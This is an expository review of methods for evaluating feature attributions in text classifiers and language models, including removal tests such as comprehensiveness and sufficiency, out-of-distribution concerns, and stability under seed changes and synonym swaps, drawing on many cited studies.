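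The proof is certainly correct, but nearly everything of interest is in the assumption that equally good models can rank features differently. One ranking obviously can't agree with two models that disagree, as Caraker and colleagues concede when they compare their theorem with Arrow's theorem on voting. The important question is how often equally good models disagree, and here they offer a symmetry argument. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model in which their scores are also swapped.

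Real features are rarely exact duplicates, so the experiments matter more. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of the size of cell nuclei, with a correlation of 0.98, changed order in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Two others, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so in only 2%. In a dataset of loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. Correlated features must therefore also be about equally useful for their order to be unstable, although the paper claims that ranking collinear features amounts to a coin flip. Such instability seems to be common in tabular data. Of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order differed from the majority in more than 10% of 20 retrained models.

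Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to average the scores over many models, usually 25 or more, and to report near-equal features as tied. The resulting ranking leaves some pairs undecided, and it describes the models that the training procedure tends to produce rather than one particular model. That is sensible for a scientist looking for the factors behind a disease, but much less so for a developer who wants to know why the model in use made a mistake. Training 25 copies of a large language model would also be prohibitively expensive.

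A foil removes one source of disagreement here. Wang and Wang showed that adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class in a linear classifier changes no prediction. Suppose a linear model has weights of 2 for "dog" and 4 for "from" when scoring "barking", and 0.5 and 4 when scoring "crying". A second model adds 3 to the weight of "dog" and subtracts 3 from the weight of "from" for every word it can predict. The two models always make the same predictions, but for "barking" the first ranks "from" higher and the second ranks "dog" higher. With "crying" as the foil, both models give contrastive scores of 1.5 for "dog" and 0 for "from".

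The foil doesn't help with "dreadful" and "awful". If one classifier relies on the first word to choose "negative" over "positive" and another relies on the second, their contrastive rankings conflict as much as their ordinary ones, and the four-line proof applies unchanged.

How much of this carries over to text is uncertain. A column in a table means the same thing for every patient, but the third token of a sentence could be anything, so it isn't clear what a group of correlated features would be in text. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times on a sentiment task and ranked tokens by how much attention they received. They counted a pair of neighbouring tokens as unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about their order, so one dissenting model out of five was enough. They found that 14.5% of pairs were unstable, including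 "not" and "bad". But the rankings of all the tokens in a sentence were still highly correlated, at 0.956 on average.

Adding random noise to the attention weights instead of retraining raised the share to 88%. That figure is weaker evidence about equally good models, because the noise was roughly 20 times as large as the changes from fine-tuning. Both experiments also use raw attention, which is a doubtful measure of importance.

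In another test, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based classifiers on newsgroup posts, with word frequencies as the features. The top-ranked word was unstable for 60% of the posts, although only two pairs of words passed the 10% threshold in the overall ranking. An explanation of a single post can be much less stable than a ranking for the whole dataset. They call their results on attention preliminary and say that a theorem for transformers would need different definitions.

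Even where the theorem fully applies, it concerns a set of possible models. A fixed method applied to a single trained model gives the same ranking every time, and that ranking may describe the model perfectly.

### Correct scores for irrelevant features

Other proofs concern features that have no statistical link to what the model predicts. Suppose a classifier judges whether a reviewer liked a film from a, the amount of praise in the review, and b, the amount of praise in the same person's reviews of other films. Some people praise everything, so a reflects both the reviewer's opinion of this film and their general enthusiasm, while b reflects only the enthusiasm. The best prediction is a − b. On its own, b doesn't help predict whether the reviewer liked this film, but the model needs it to correct a. Statisticians call b a suppressor variable.

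*Explainable AI needs formalization* summarizes proofs by Kindermans and colleagues and by Wilming and colleagues that many explanation methods give suppressors non-zero importance. For linear models, gradient methods and LRP amount to reporting the weights, and the weight of b here is −1. Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations have the same problem. A counterfactual edit could turn "liked" into "disliked" by adding praise to the reviewer's other reviews, without changing the review of this film.

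Whether this is a failure is debatable. The model uses b, so a map that gave b no score would be unfaithful to the model. But it would be a mistake to read the map as a description of the data and conclude that praise for other films is a sign of dislike for this one. Someone who wants to know what goes into a good prediction needs to see b, but its score would mislead a reader looking for evidence about the film.

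A foil sometimes removes the suppressor b from the explanation. Suppose the model had to pick the reviewer's favourite among several films, and each film's logit was the praise for that film minus b. Subtracting one film's logit from another's would then cancel b. In the original task, the model chooses between "liked" and "disliked", and b keeps its score because it affects the difference between those two logits.

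## Tests that remove or replace the highlighted words

The theorems don't establish how well attribution scores describe the models people actually train. Researchers usually test this by removing the highest-scoring words and running the model again. If the scores are faithful, the output should change a lot without those words and stay much the same when only those words remain.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

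*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, made these two expectations measurable. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the top-ranked words. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency gap = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on a full review, 0.40 without the top words and 0.70 with only the top words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and the sufficiency gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency gap. *ERASER* calls the second measure just "sufficiency", although a lower value is better. Either number can be negative if the probability rises when part of the text is removed.

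Both measures depend on how many words count as top-ranked, so *ERASER* averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and reports random scores for comparison. For one film-review classifier, comprehensiveness was 0.187 with LIME, 0.142 with gradients, 0.129 with attention and 0.058 with random scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses both measures, but with log-probabilities. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.40 then counts as 0.81, the same as a fall from 0.09 to 0.04. This suits language models, because even their most likely next token may have a low probability.

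Low comprehensiveness is hard to interpret. As with erasure, removing "dreadful" may change nothing while "awful" is still in the review. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, adapt the measures to chatbots by removing whole sentences from the prompt and checking how much of the original statement survives in the new response. They measure what survives rather than what is lost, so for them low comprehensiveness is good. The same difficulty arises when the model remembers the removed information from training. For example, it may well write a famous person's birthplace even after the sentence giving it is removed from the prompt.

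The test also favours methods that work by removal. An erasure score, for example, is the comprehensiveness of a single word. Huang and Chan expect a similar advantage for Value Zeroing, which zeroes a token's internal vectors and measures the effect. It came first on average in their deletion tests with Llama, but raw attention beat it with Mistral.

### How models react to broken text

Removing the highlighted word "dreadful" from "a film so dreadful that I walked out" leaves "a film so that I walked out". Text like this rarely if ever appears in the model's training data. If the model's confidence falls, it may be because "dreadful" mattered or because the sentence no longer makes sense. This is the out-of-distribution objection, and it applies even more to the sufficiency test, where the input may be only a handful of disconnected words.

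Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much the objection could matter. They added a second model to an ordinary classifier to recognize whether a text is intact, has lost its top words or consists only of its top words. The original classifier still handles intact texts. The combined system outputs a confidence of 0 in the predicted label when the top words are missing, and 1 when only the top words are present.

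On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention maps from 0.18 to 0.89. The maps and the predictions on intact reviews did not change. The comprehensiveness of random scores rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any real method achieved on the original classifier. The addition also reversed the order of the methods, moving LIME from first to last, behind Integrated Gradients and attention.

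The experiment shows that comprehensiveness can rise nearly fivefold with no change in how the model treats real text or in what the explanation highlights. The measure therefore depends on how the model treats altered text, which the explanation wasn't meant to cover. The experiment doesn't show that published scores are wrong, because no ordinary classifier contains such a detector.

One remedy is to remove the top words from the training data as well and retrain the model, so that it has learned from texts with missing words. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is different from the one being explained. It could also learn to rely on "awful" once "dreadful" has been removed. Another remedy, EVAL-X, trains a separate model on randomly masked texts and tests whether it can predict the label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues found that a method can get a perfect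 score on this test by choosing words that encode the label, whether or not they are evidence for it.

### Letting an editor fill the gaps

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh have a second language model rewrite the top-ranked words, which avoids leaving gaps in the text. MiCE uses a similar editor to find explanations, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use theirs to evaluate attribution methods. If a method has found the words that matter, the editor should need to change only a few of them to flip the label.

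They first trained three editors, two from the Pythia family and one called GPT-J. Each editor saw texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, together with the correct label, and learned to write out the full text. The test then works as follows:

1. The model being explained, Gemma, classifies a text.
2. An attribution method ranks the tokens, using the second most likely label as the foil.
3. The researchers mask the top 10% of tokens, and the editor rewrites the text to fit the foil.
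4. If Gemma still gives the original label, they mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The score is the average share of tokens masked, and a text that never flips counts as 50%. Lower scores are better. The study used 200 texts from each of three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and news articles on four topics (AG-News). It tested two versions of Gemma, one fine-tuned for each task and one tuned only to follow instructions.

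For each version of Gemma, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-tuned Gemma on SST-2, replacing words with a placeholder made 93% to 100% of sentences out-of-distribution, and blocking attention to the words did so for 63% to 81%. The figure was at most 3% with the Pythia editors and 5% to 11% with GPT-J.

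The most worrying result came from plain deletion, which left 20% of sentences out of distribution when the words were selected by gradient norm, but 84% when they were selected by gradient times input. A deletion test can therefore rank one method above another because of how deleting the selected words damages the sentence. The method rankings for the instruction-tuned model support this, since they were largely the same across the three editors but quite different with the cruder replacements.

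Hardly any sentences were out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned Gemma with any kind of replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this to mean that fine-tuned models cope better with damaged text, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of language. If so, the model may just have become worse at detecting odd sentences, and the low rates would be less reassuring.

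The results for SST-2, averaged over the three editors, were:

| Method | Fine-tuned: tokens masked | Fine-tuned: labels flipped | Instruction-tuned: tokens masked | Instruction-tuned: labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 68% | 41.2% | 33% |
| Erasure | 35.2% | 54% | 41.1% | 30% |
| Gradient times input | 41.0% | 32% | 43.2% | 27% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1% | 20% | 44.7% | 24% |
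| KernelSHAP | 45.0% | 21% | 43.7% | 25% |
| Random | 45.0% | 22% | 44.6% | 21% |

For the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm clearly beat random choice, but Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP did not. Results on the full film reviews were similar. For the instruction-tuned model, the best methods beat random choice by only about 3 points. On news topics, no method had much of an advantage with either model, and none consistently beat random choice with the instruction-tuned one.

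The flip rates are more informative than the masking percentages. Since every failure counts as 50%, one can work out the average for the texts that did flip, and for the fine-tuned model it is about 26% for the gradient norm and 27% for random choice. A good map therefore made the editor succeed on three times as many texts, but not with fewer words when it succeeded. (The texts that flip under random choice are probably the easier ones.)

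The editor limits what the test can establish. It freely rewrites the text around the unmasked words, so it can sometimes flip the label by replacing a neutral word with praise. The neutral word then looks important, even though it had no part in the original prediction. Yin and Neubig's distinction between "why" and "how" also applies here, because the test grades an answer to "why" by how much it helps answer "how".

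### Why the weak methods may have failed

Every map in this study was contrastive, so naming a foil clearly did not rescue the weak methods. However, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed two of the contrastive maps in an unusual way. For Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, they divided the target's map and the foil's map each by its own length before subtracting:

S(target) / ‖S(target)‖ − S(foil) / ‖S(foil)‖

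If the two maps are normalized before one is subtracted from the other, the result no longer explains the difference between the two logits. For example, if two words have scores of 2 and 4 for the target and 1 and 2 for the foil, the correct contrastive scores are 1 and 2. But the two maps have the same proportions, so normalization makes them identical and the difference is zero for both words. With real scores, any remaining difference in such a case would be mostly estimation error.

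It is hard to tell how much harm this did. If the two labels' logits are near opposites, as in many two-label classifiers, their maps are also near opposites, and normalizing them doesn't change the order of the words. Integrated Gradients also used only five points along its path, which may have been too few. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence against a careful implementation of the method. Gradient times input had neither problem and still did much worse than the gradient norm.

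Another, deeper reason may be that success in this test depends on knowing where a rewrite would change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can fail at such questions, though it doesn't strictly cover the normalized versions, which are not linear. The gradient norm measures only how strongly the output responds to changes in a word, which is closer to what the editor needs.

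### Do contrastive maps do better than ordinary ones?

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did not test any ordinary maps, so their study can't show whether the foil helped. There appears to be no published removal test that compares contrastive and ordinary maps of the same text model. The nearest studies each lack one part of it:

- *Contrast-CAT* did better than other attribution methods in removal tests on several text models, including Llama 2. But its contrast is between texts, not between a target and a foil.
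- *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) scores the features of an input by whether they make it resemble one set of examples more than a set of foils. It uses insertion and deletion tests, but on image models.
- Eberle and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on text, but against words marked by people.

Such a comparison would also be harder to set up than it seems, because the result can depend on what one measures after removing a word. In the linear model of the dog sentence, with the fourth word "bark" included, the ordinary map for "barking" ranks "from" first, and the contrastive map with the foil "crying" ranks "dog" first.

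| | Without "from" | Without "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of "barking" | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Fall in the lead of "barking" over "crying" | 0 | 1.5 |

The ordinary map does slightly better on comprehensiveness, while the contrastive map does much better on the lead over "crying". Both results are valid because each map correctly explains a different thing. Using only comprehensiveness could therefore make contrastive maps look less faithful than they are, and using only the lead over the foil would create the opposite bias.

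The second measure is easy to apply when there are two possible answers. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) masks words and records the probability of the predicted answer minus that of the alternative. It uses this difference to compare words chosen by people, the model itself and LRP. One could test ordinary and contrastive maps the same way, ideally with maps of the log-probability as a third group.

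### Keeping the same amount of text

Another way to soften the damage is to remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, proposed two measures of this kind. Each token has a score between 0 and 1, and the test keeps its embedding with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero. A word with a score of 0.8 therefore survives in about four runs out of five. The test then measures how far the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary have moved, using the Hellinger distance:

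D = (1/√2) × √ Σ (√p(w) − √q(w))²

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities of word w before and after the change. If D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, the two measures are

keeping = max(0, D₀ − D(high scores kept)) / D₀

removing = D(high scores removed) / D₀

Higher is better for both. The first corresponds to sufficiency and the second to comprehensiveness.

Huang and Chan noticed that a method can do well here by giving every word a high score. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, and the more words the model receives, the closer its output stays to the original. On full film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the keeping measure. Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. Of the eight methods, only Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM beat random scores, and it kept 62 words.

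Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. They raise all of a map's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score is π. If two words have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, their average is 0.6. Squaring the scores gives 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.4, so α = 2 is the right power for π = 0.4. The words' ranking by score stays the same. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

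The averages over five datasets leave most methods with a small lead over random scores, or none:

| Method | Llama, keeping | Llama, removing | Mistral, keeping | Mistral, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Raw attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
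| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

On the keeping measure, attribution methods beat random scores by at most about 0.1. On the removing measure with Mistral, the best method beats random scores by 0.021, and gradient times input does worse than random. On the SST-2 sentences with Mistral, random scores beat every method on the removing measure.

Llama's figures for removing words look better, but in large part because of one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values were far higher than elsewhere. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages about 0.55 and random scores about 0.50. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage, because Huang and Chan used these same measures to choose how many of the model's layers it uses, separately for each dataset and model. Results were similar with a larger Llama of 70 billion parameters. Grad-ELLM again came first at removing words, with 0.420 against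 0.377 for random scores, and Integrated Gradients was below random.

The attribution methods also beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. They showed no advantage for the few darkest words, which are the ones people usually look at in an attribution map. Huang and Chan don't know whether the maps rank the top words wrongly or the model can't do the task without most of the text. The second explanation would be a flaw in the test, and they concede that text with zeroed embeddings may still be unlike natural text.

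These measures would not suit contrastive maps anyway. The Hellinger distance covers the whole vocabulary, so a shift in probability from "walking" to "sleeping" counts as much as a similar shift from "barking" to "crying".

### Changing features inside the model

Changing something inside the model instead of the input avoids broken text. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognizable, such as praise.

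Researchers working with GPT-2 small trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of a film-review sentence from its features. They then used SHAP to score each feature by its contribution to the classifier's prediction. To check the scores, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how the logit of "wonderful" changed relative to the logit of "awful". This is a contrastive measure, with "awful" as the foil.

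Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores correlated with the size of the measured effects at 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the classifier, so SHAP partly recovered which features matter. It did not recover whether a feature favours "wonderful" or "awful"; those correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. Integrated Gradients did about the same. The methods agreed with one another far better than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

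The result for direction is weaker evidence against the SHAP scores than it seems, because the scores were averaged over 2,000 sentences. For a linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in a reference sample. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. The raw weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.41. When Xie and Al-Moubayed instead used separate SHAP scores for each sentence and switched off active features, the correlations with direction were positive, but only 0.14 and 0.09.

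Some of the remaining gap may also have causes other than SHAP. SHAP was used to explain the classifiers, but the experiment changed GPT-2, and a feature that helps a classifier predict sentiment need not influence GPT-2's choice of words. The SHAP values for the linear classifier were exact, so any mismatch for that classifier must come from the difference between it and GPT-2, from the averaging, or from how the experiment measured effects.

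In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the sentiment of 100 sentences, either by adding an emotional clause to a neutral sentence or by deleting the only emotional word. SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time after an addition and 52% of the time after a deletion, where chance is 50%. Like highlighted words, the SHAP scores were much better at showing the effect of something present than of something missing. All these results come from one layer of one small model on one task.

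### Training models to expect gaps

An alternative to repairing the test is to train a model to handle inputs with missing words as a normal case. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, proposed this in August 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The attribution scores must predict the effect of intervening on the model (agreement), and the intervention must produce the kind of input the model was trained on (validity). The usual deletion test on a standard language model fails the validity condition.

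Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens instead of only predicting the next one. During training, the share of masked tokens varies from none to all. The attribution method is ordinary erasure, which replaces a word with a mask and measures the change in the target's logit.

Earlier work had added masking when fine-tuning a model for a task, while Steerling-8B is trained with it from the start. The loss in performance seems moderate. Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the model also routes predictions through labelled concepts.

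Training the model to fill gaps is probably the most direct answer to the out-of-distribution objection, but the score then measures what a word adds to its context. In "Can you stop the ___ from barking", the model can infer "dog" from the other words, so masking "dog" may have little effect on its predictions of later words.

Valid removal also doesn't solve erasure's problem with words that can stand in for each other, such as "dreadful" and "awful". Each word's score of zero would be accurate for masking that word alone, but the scores would not predict the effect of masking both, which is a failure of agreement. The method also doesn't help with the many models that never saw a mask in training. Madsen and colleagues define their scores only for the target, though a foil would be easy to add because the same two runs also give its logit.

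## Tests of whether attributions stay stable

Stability tests compare attribution maps with each other, not with the model's behaviour as removal tests do. Researchers change something that should not matter, such as the model's random initial weights or the choice between two synonyms, and measure how much the map changes. This avoids the broken text that removing words can produce, and researchers don't need to know beforehand what the model relied on, but they have to decide which changes should not matter.

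### The random seed

Before training, software fills the new parts of a model with random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in these initial numbers. They used four datasets (short and long film reviews, financial headlines and biographies) and four pretrained networks, including BERT and RoBERTa. Both classifiers in a pair started from the same pretrained network, so only the layers on top began differently. The two classifiers gave the same label to the vast majority of texts, and the comparison included only those texts.

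For each text, the researchers took the top quarter of tokens in each map and computed the Jaccard index of the two sets, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In a text of 40 tokens, each set has 10. If the sets share 8, the index is 8/12, or 0.67. For two unrelated maps, the index would be about 0.14.

They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose top layers were random and untrained. The averages over all 16 combinations of dataset and network were:

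| Method | Two seeds | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

So a new seed replaces roughly two or three of every ten top tokens. In the second column, a trained classifier's gradient map resembles an "untrained" classifier's map as closely as it resembles the map from a second training run. This is not surprising, because the "untrained" classifier kept the trained one's network below the top layers, and gradients pass back through that whole network. KernelSHAP, which uses only the outputs, usually distinguished the two classifiers, although even its maps overlapped by 0.85 for RoBERTa on long film reviews.

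Zafar and colleagues then ran a removal test on the untrained classifiers, counting how many tokens they had to replace before the label changed. Every method needed fewer replacements than a random order, and with BERT on short film reviews, KernelSHAP needed only about half as many. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure, because they expected maps of an untrained model to do no better than chance. That expectation seems wrong, because a classifier with random top layers still computes a definite function of the text, and a faithful map should find the tokens that affect it. The result shows that a good removal score is no evidence that the model has learned anything sensible.

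The seed test is meant to check implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom that networks computing the same function must get the same scores. But classifiers can assign the same labels without computing the same function. Exact Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs for a text and its masked versions, so if two models get different values, their outputs must differ on at least one of these inputs. Differences between KernelSHAP maps therefore come from sampling error or from differences in the functions the models compute.

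Real differences between the two classifiers are quite likely. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy is one cause, since many words in a favourable review praise the film. The classifiers can then rely on different words, as with "dreadful" and "awful", and a reader would go wrong only by treating either map as a fact about the review rather than about the classifier.

### The wording of the text

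Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, searched for synonyms that disturb a map as much as possible:

1. Rank the words of a text by erasure.
2. Starting with the most important word, try up to 50 near-synonyms of the same part of speech.
3. Discard any version that changes the label or moves the overall meaning too far, judged by a separate model's embedding of the sentence.
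4. Keep the version whose map differs most from the original map, then go on to the next word.

In one case the search turned "a sometimes tedious film" into "a sometimes exasperating film", then replaced "film" with "flick" and finally "sometimes" with "occasionally". The classifier labelled all four versions negative, but the Integrated Gradients map looked different each time.

The study is best known for finding that changing under 10% of the words lowers the rank correlation with the original map by over 20%. For Integrated Gradients on short film reviews, the correlation was 0.65 with DistilBERT and 0.64 with RoBERTa (identical rankings would give 1). With 40% to 50% of the words changed, it fell to 0.31 and 0.42, respectively. LIME's maps changed by similar amounts.

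But choosing randomly among the permitted synonyms already reduced the correlation to about 0.80 for both models, so more than half of the loss occurred without any attempt to disturb the map. This makes the result more relevant to ordinary use, where nobody is attacking the explanation, but it also means the instability is milder than it appears from the headline figure.

Some of the change in attributions is also legitimate, because the search replaces the most important words first, and "exasperating" may deserve a different score from "tedious". The new sentences are less natural too. GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, rose from about 131 for the original short reviews to about 286 for the versions selected with DistilBERT.

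In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) also looked for the synonyms that changed the ranking most, but added the condition that the model's output score could change only slightly. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT on three datasets and each method's comprehensiveness on the first.

| Method | Stability: short film reviews | Stability: Yelp reviews | Stability: news | Comprehensiveness: short film reviews |
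|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.843 | 0.371 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.761 | 0.420 |
| Erasure | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.609 | 0.498 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.002 | 0.115 | 0.562 |
| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 0.559 | 0.390 | 0.257 |
| Random | −0.343 | −0.254 | −0.392 | 0.202 |

LIME has the best comprehensiveness and nearly the worst stability, so the two tests don't measure the same thing. Random scores have a correlation below the zero expected of unrelated rankings because they give a new ranking on every try and the search keeps the worst result. LIME also relies on random samples, so the search can pick out sampling noise in the same way, and LIME's low stability may have little to do with synonyms.

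In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), Sakib, Wang and colleagues replaced words at random instead of using a search. They gave each word a 20% chance of being swapped for a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database, and explained the classifications with SHAP. Their stability score fell by 10% to 14% for BERT and by 9% to 10% for RoBERTa. For BERT on short film reviews, the score fell from 0.110 to 0.095.

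However, this score is the average similarity between the SHAP scores of different texts with the same label, calculated first for the original texts and then for the paraphrased ones. It doesn't compare a text with its own paraphrase. Two reviews can be negative for different reasons, and the fifth word of one doesn't correspond to the fifth word of the other, so a low score doesn't mean the explanations are faulty. The drop after paraphrasing shows that something changed, but not that any review's attributions changed more than they should have. The conclusions also describe DistilBERT's explanations as more robust to paraphrasing, although its score fell by 13% to 23% from values that were already close to zero.

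### Words or sentences

If credit moves between neighbouring words, adding up the scores over a sentence should hide the movement. For example, if a sentence contains both "dreadful" and "awful", its total score can be the same for a classifier that relies on "dreadful" and one that relies on "awful".

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, repeated the seed test with sentences as the unit. They used long film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles that were either neutral or promotional, and mostly computed SHAP scores by leaving out whole sentences. For BERT on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical for both seeds in 53% of reviews, while the top quarter of tokens was never identical. Sentence maps agreed better than token maps in 8 of 12 combinations of dataset and model, with median gains of 5 to 22 points on a Jaccard scale of 0 to 100.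 In the other four, all on Wikipedia articles, they agreed less well by 4 to 25 points. A promotional tone may be spread over many sentences of similar importance, which would make their order easy to change, though the study didn't test this.

Sentence maps also did better than token maps at distinguishing a trained classifier from an untrained one in 10 of 12 cases. Part of this advantage comes from having fewer units, and would appear even if sentence maps contained no more information. In a text of four sentences, the top quarter is a single sentence, so the Jaccard index can only be 0 or 1. Two unrelated sentence maps would pick different sentences three times out of four, giving a median of 0, while equally unrelated token maps would usually share a few tokens and score above 0. With Integrated Gradients, sentence maps usually agreed better across seeds but were worse at distinguishing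 trained from untrained classifiers.

Coarser units don't always make attributions more stable under rewording either. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests a method for finding the parts of a conversation that led a chatbot to give an unsafe answer, though it is not one of the standard attribution methods. When the researchers paraphrased the user's messages, the method's F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for whole turns of the conversation, but only from 91.4 to 88.0 for shorter passages.

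### Did the model change, or only the map?

The main objection to all these tests is that the model may process the changed text differently, and then a faithful map should change too. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* against the synonym search of Sinha and colleagues, among others. They note that tiny changes to a text can make a model switch labels, so texts that look alike to people can lead to quite different computations. Requiring the label to stay the same is a weak safeguard, because with two labels even completely random reasoning would give the same one half the time.

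The example of the tedious film supports them. The classifier's confidence was 98% for the original sentence, 97% after one swap, 86% after two and 57% after three. Although the label never changed, the model clearly processed the sentences differently. The reply fits RoBERTa less well, because RoBERTa's maps also changed while its average confidence stayed at 98% with up to four words changed. But confidence so close to 100% can stay the same even when the model arrives at it differently.

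Running a method several times on the same model and text rules out the model as the cause of any instability. *More Than Words* ran KernelSHAP ten times on each text. For RoBERTa on long film reviews, the median difference in overlap between runs was 67 points in favor of sentences over tokens. Since the scale ends at 100, the token overlap must have been 33 or less for at least half of the reviews. Only the random choice of subsets differed between runs, so this instability comes from the method. Taking more samples would reduce it, and erasure and Integrated Gradients don't have it at all. Adding up the token scores within each sentence did not reliably fix it, since the totals often varied more between runs than the token scores did.

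Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to bypass the model by leaving the text unchanged and adding random noise to the output probabilities. This did not change the rankings from LIME and two Shapley methods, but adding noise to the word embeddings changed them considerably. They concluded that the model is the more likely source of unstable attributions.

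The experiment supports this less than it seems to. LIME fits its linear model to the probabilities of many partial copies of a text. Giving every copy the same noise only shifts and rescales these probabilities, so the words keep their ranking however fragile the method is, as long as the scaling factor is positive. The perfectly flat results suggest that the copies did share their noise, since separate noise at the strongest setting, a variance of 1, would have swamped probabilities that lie between 0 and 1. A separate simulation is better evidence. For sentences of 20 to 40 words, the equations that LIME solves mostly had condition numbers below 13, so they don't greatly magnify small errors in the probabilities. None of this applies to gradient methods.

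Capping the change in the output, as Yin and colleagues did, excludes cases like the drop from 98% to 57%. But a model can reach the same score by another route, and they acknowledge that low stability could still come from either the model or the method. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, also look inside the model. If m(x) is the map and h(x) an internal vector, they compute

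‖(m(x) − m(x′)) / m(x)‖ / ‖(h(x) − h(x′)) / h(x)‖

for many slightly altered inputs x′ with the same label, and report the largest value. A high value means that the map changed a lot although the model's internal state hardly did, so the method looks like the culprit. Another version divides by the change in the logits. No method was completely stable on three tabular datasets, and SmoothGrad did best. They did not test text models.

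Even this measure can penalize a correct map. The function min(x, 1) has a slope of 1 at x = 0.99 and 0 at x = 1.01. The output and any smooth internal quantity barely change between these points, but the gradient correctly drops from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 0.99 and 1. It is steadier because it adds up the slope along the whole path from the baseline, so an abrupt change in slope at one point has little effect.

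Sinha and colleagues also tested a BERT model trained to resist adversarial synonyms. If fragile models cause fragile maps, its maps should have been steadier, but their correlation with the originals was only 0.53. They compared this model with DistilBERT and RoBERTa rather than with the same BERT after ordinary training, so the effect of the adversarial training is unknown.

A more direct test would use both maps on both texts. For example, researchers could remove the top words from the paraphrase, first using its own map and then using the original's. If the paraphrase's own map predicts the effect better, the model probably processes the two texts differently. If the original's map does just as well, the attribution method probably introduced the difference between the maps. This test would have the same problems as other removal tests, but it would at least compare the maps with the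 model's behavior.

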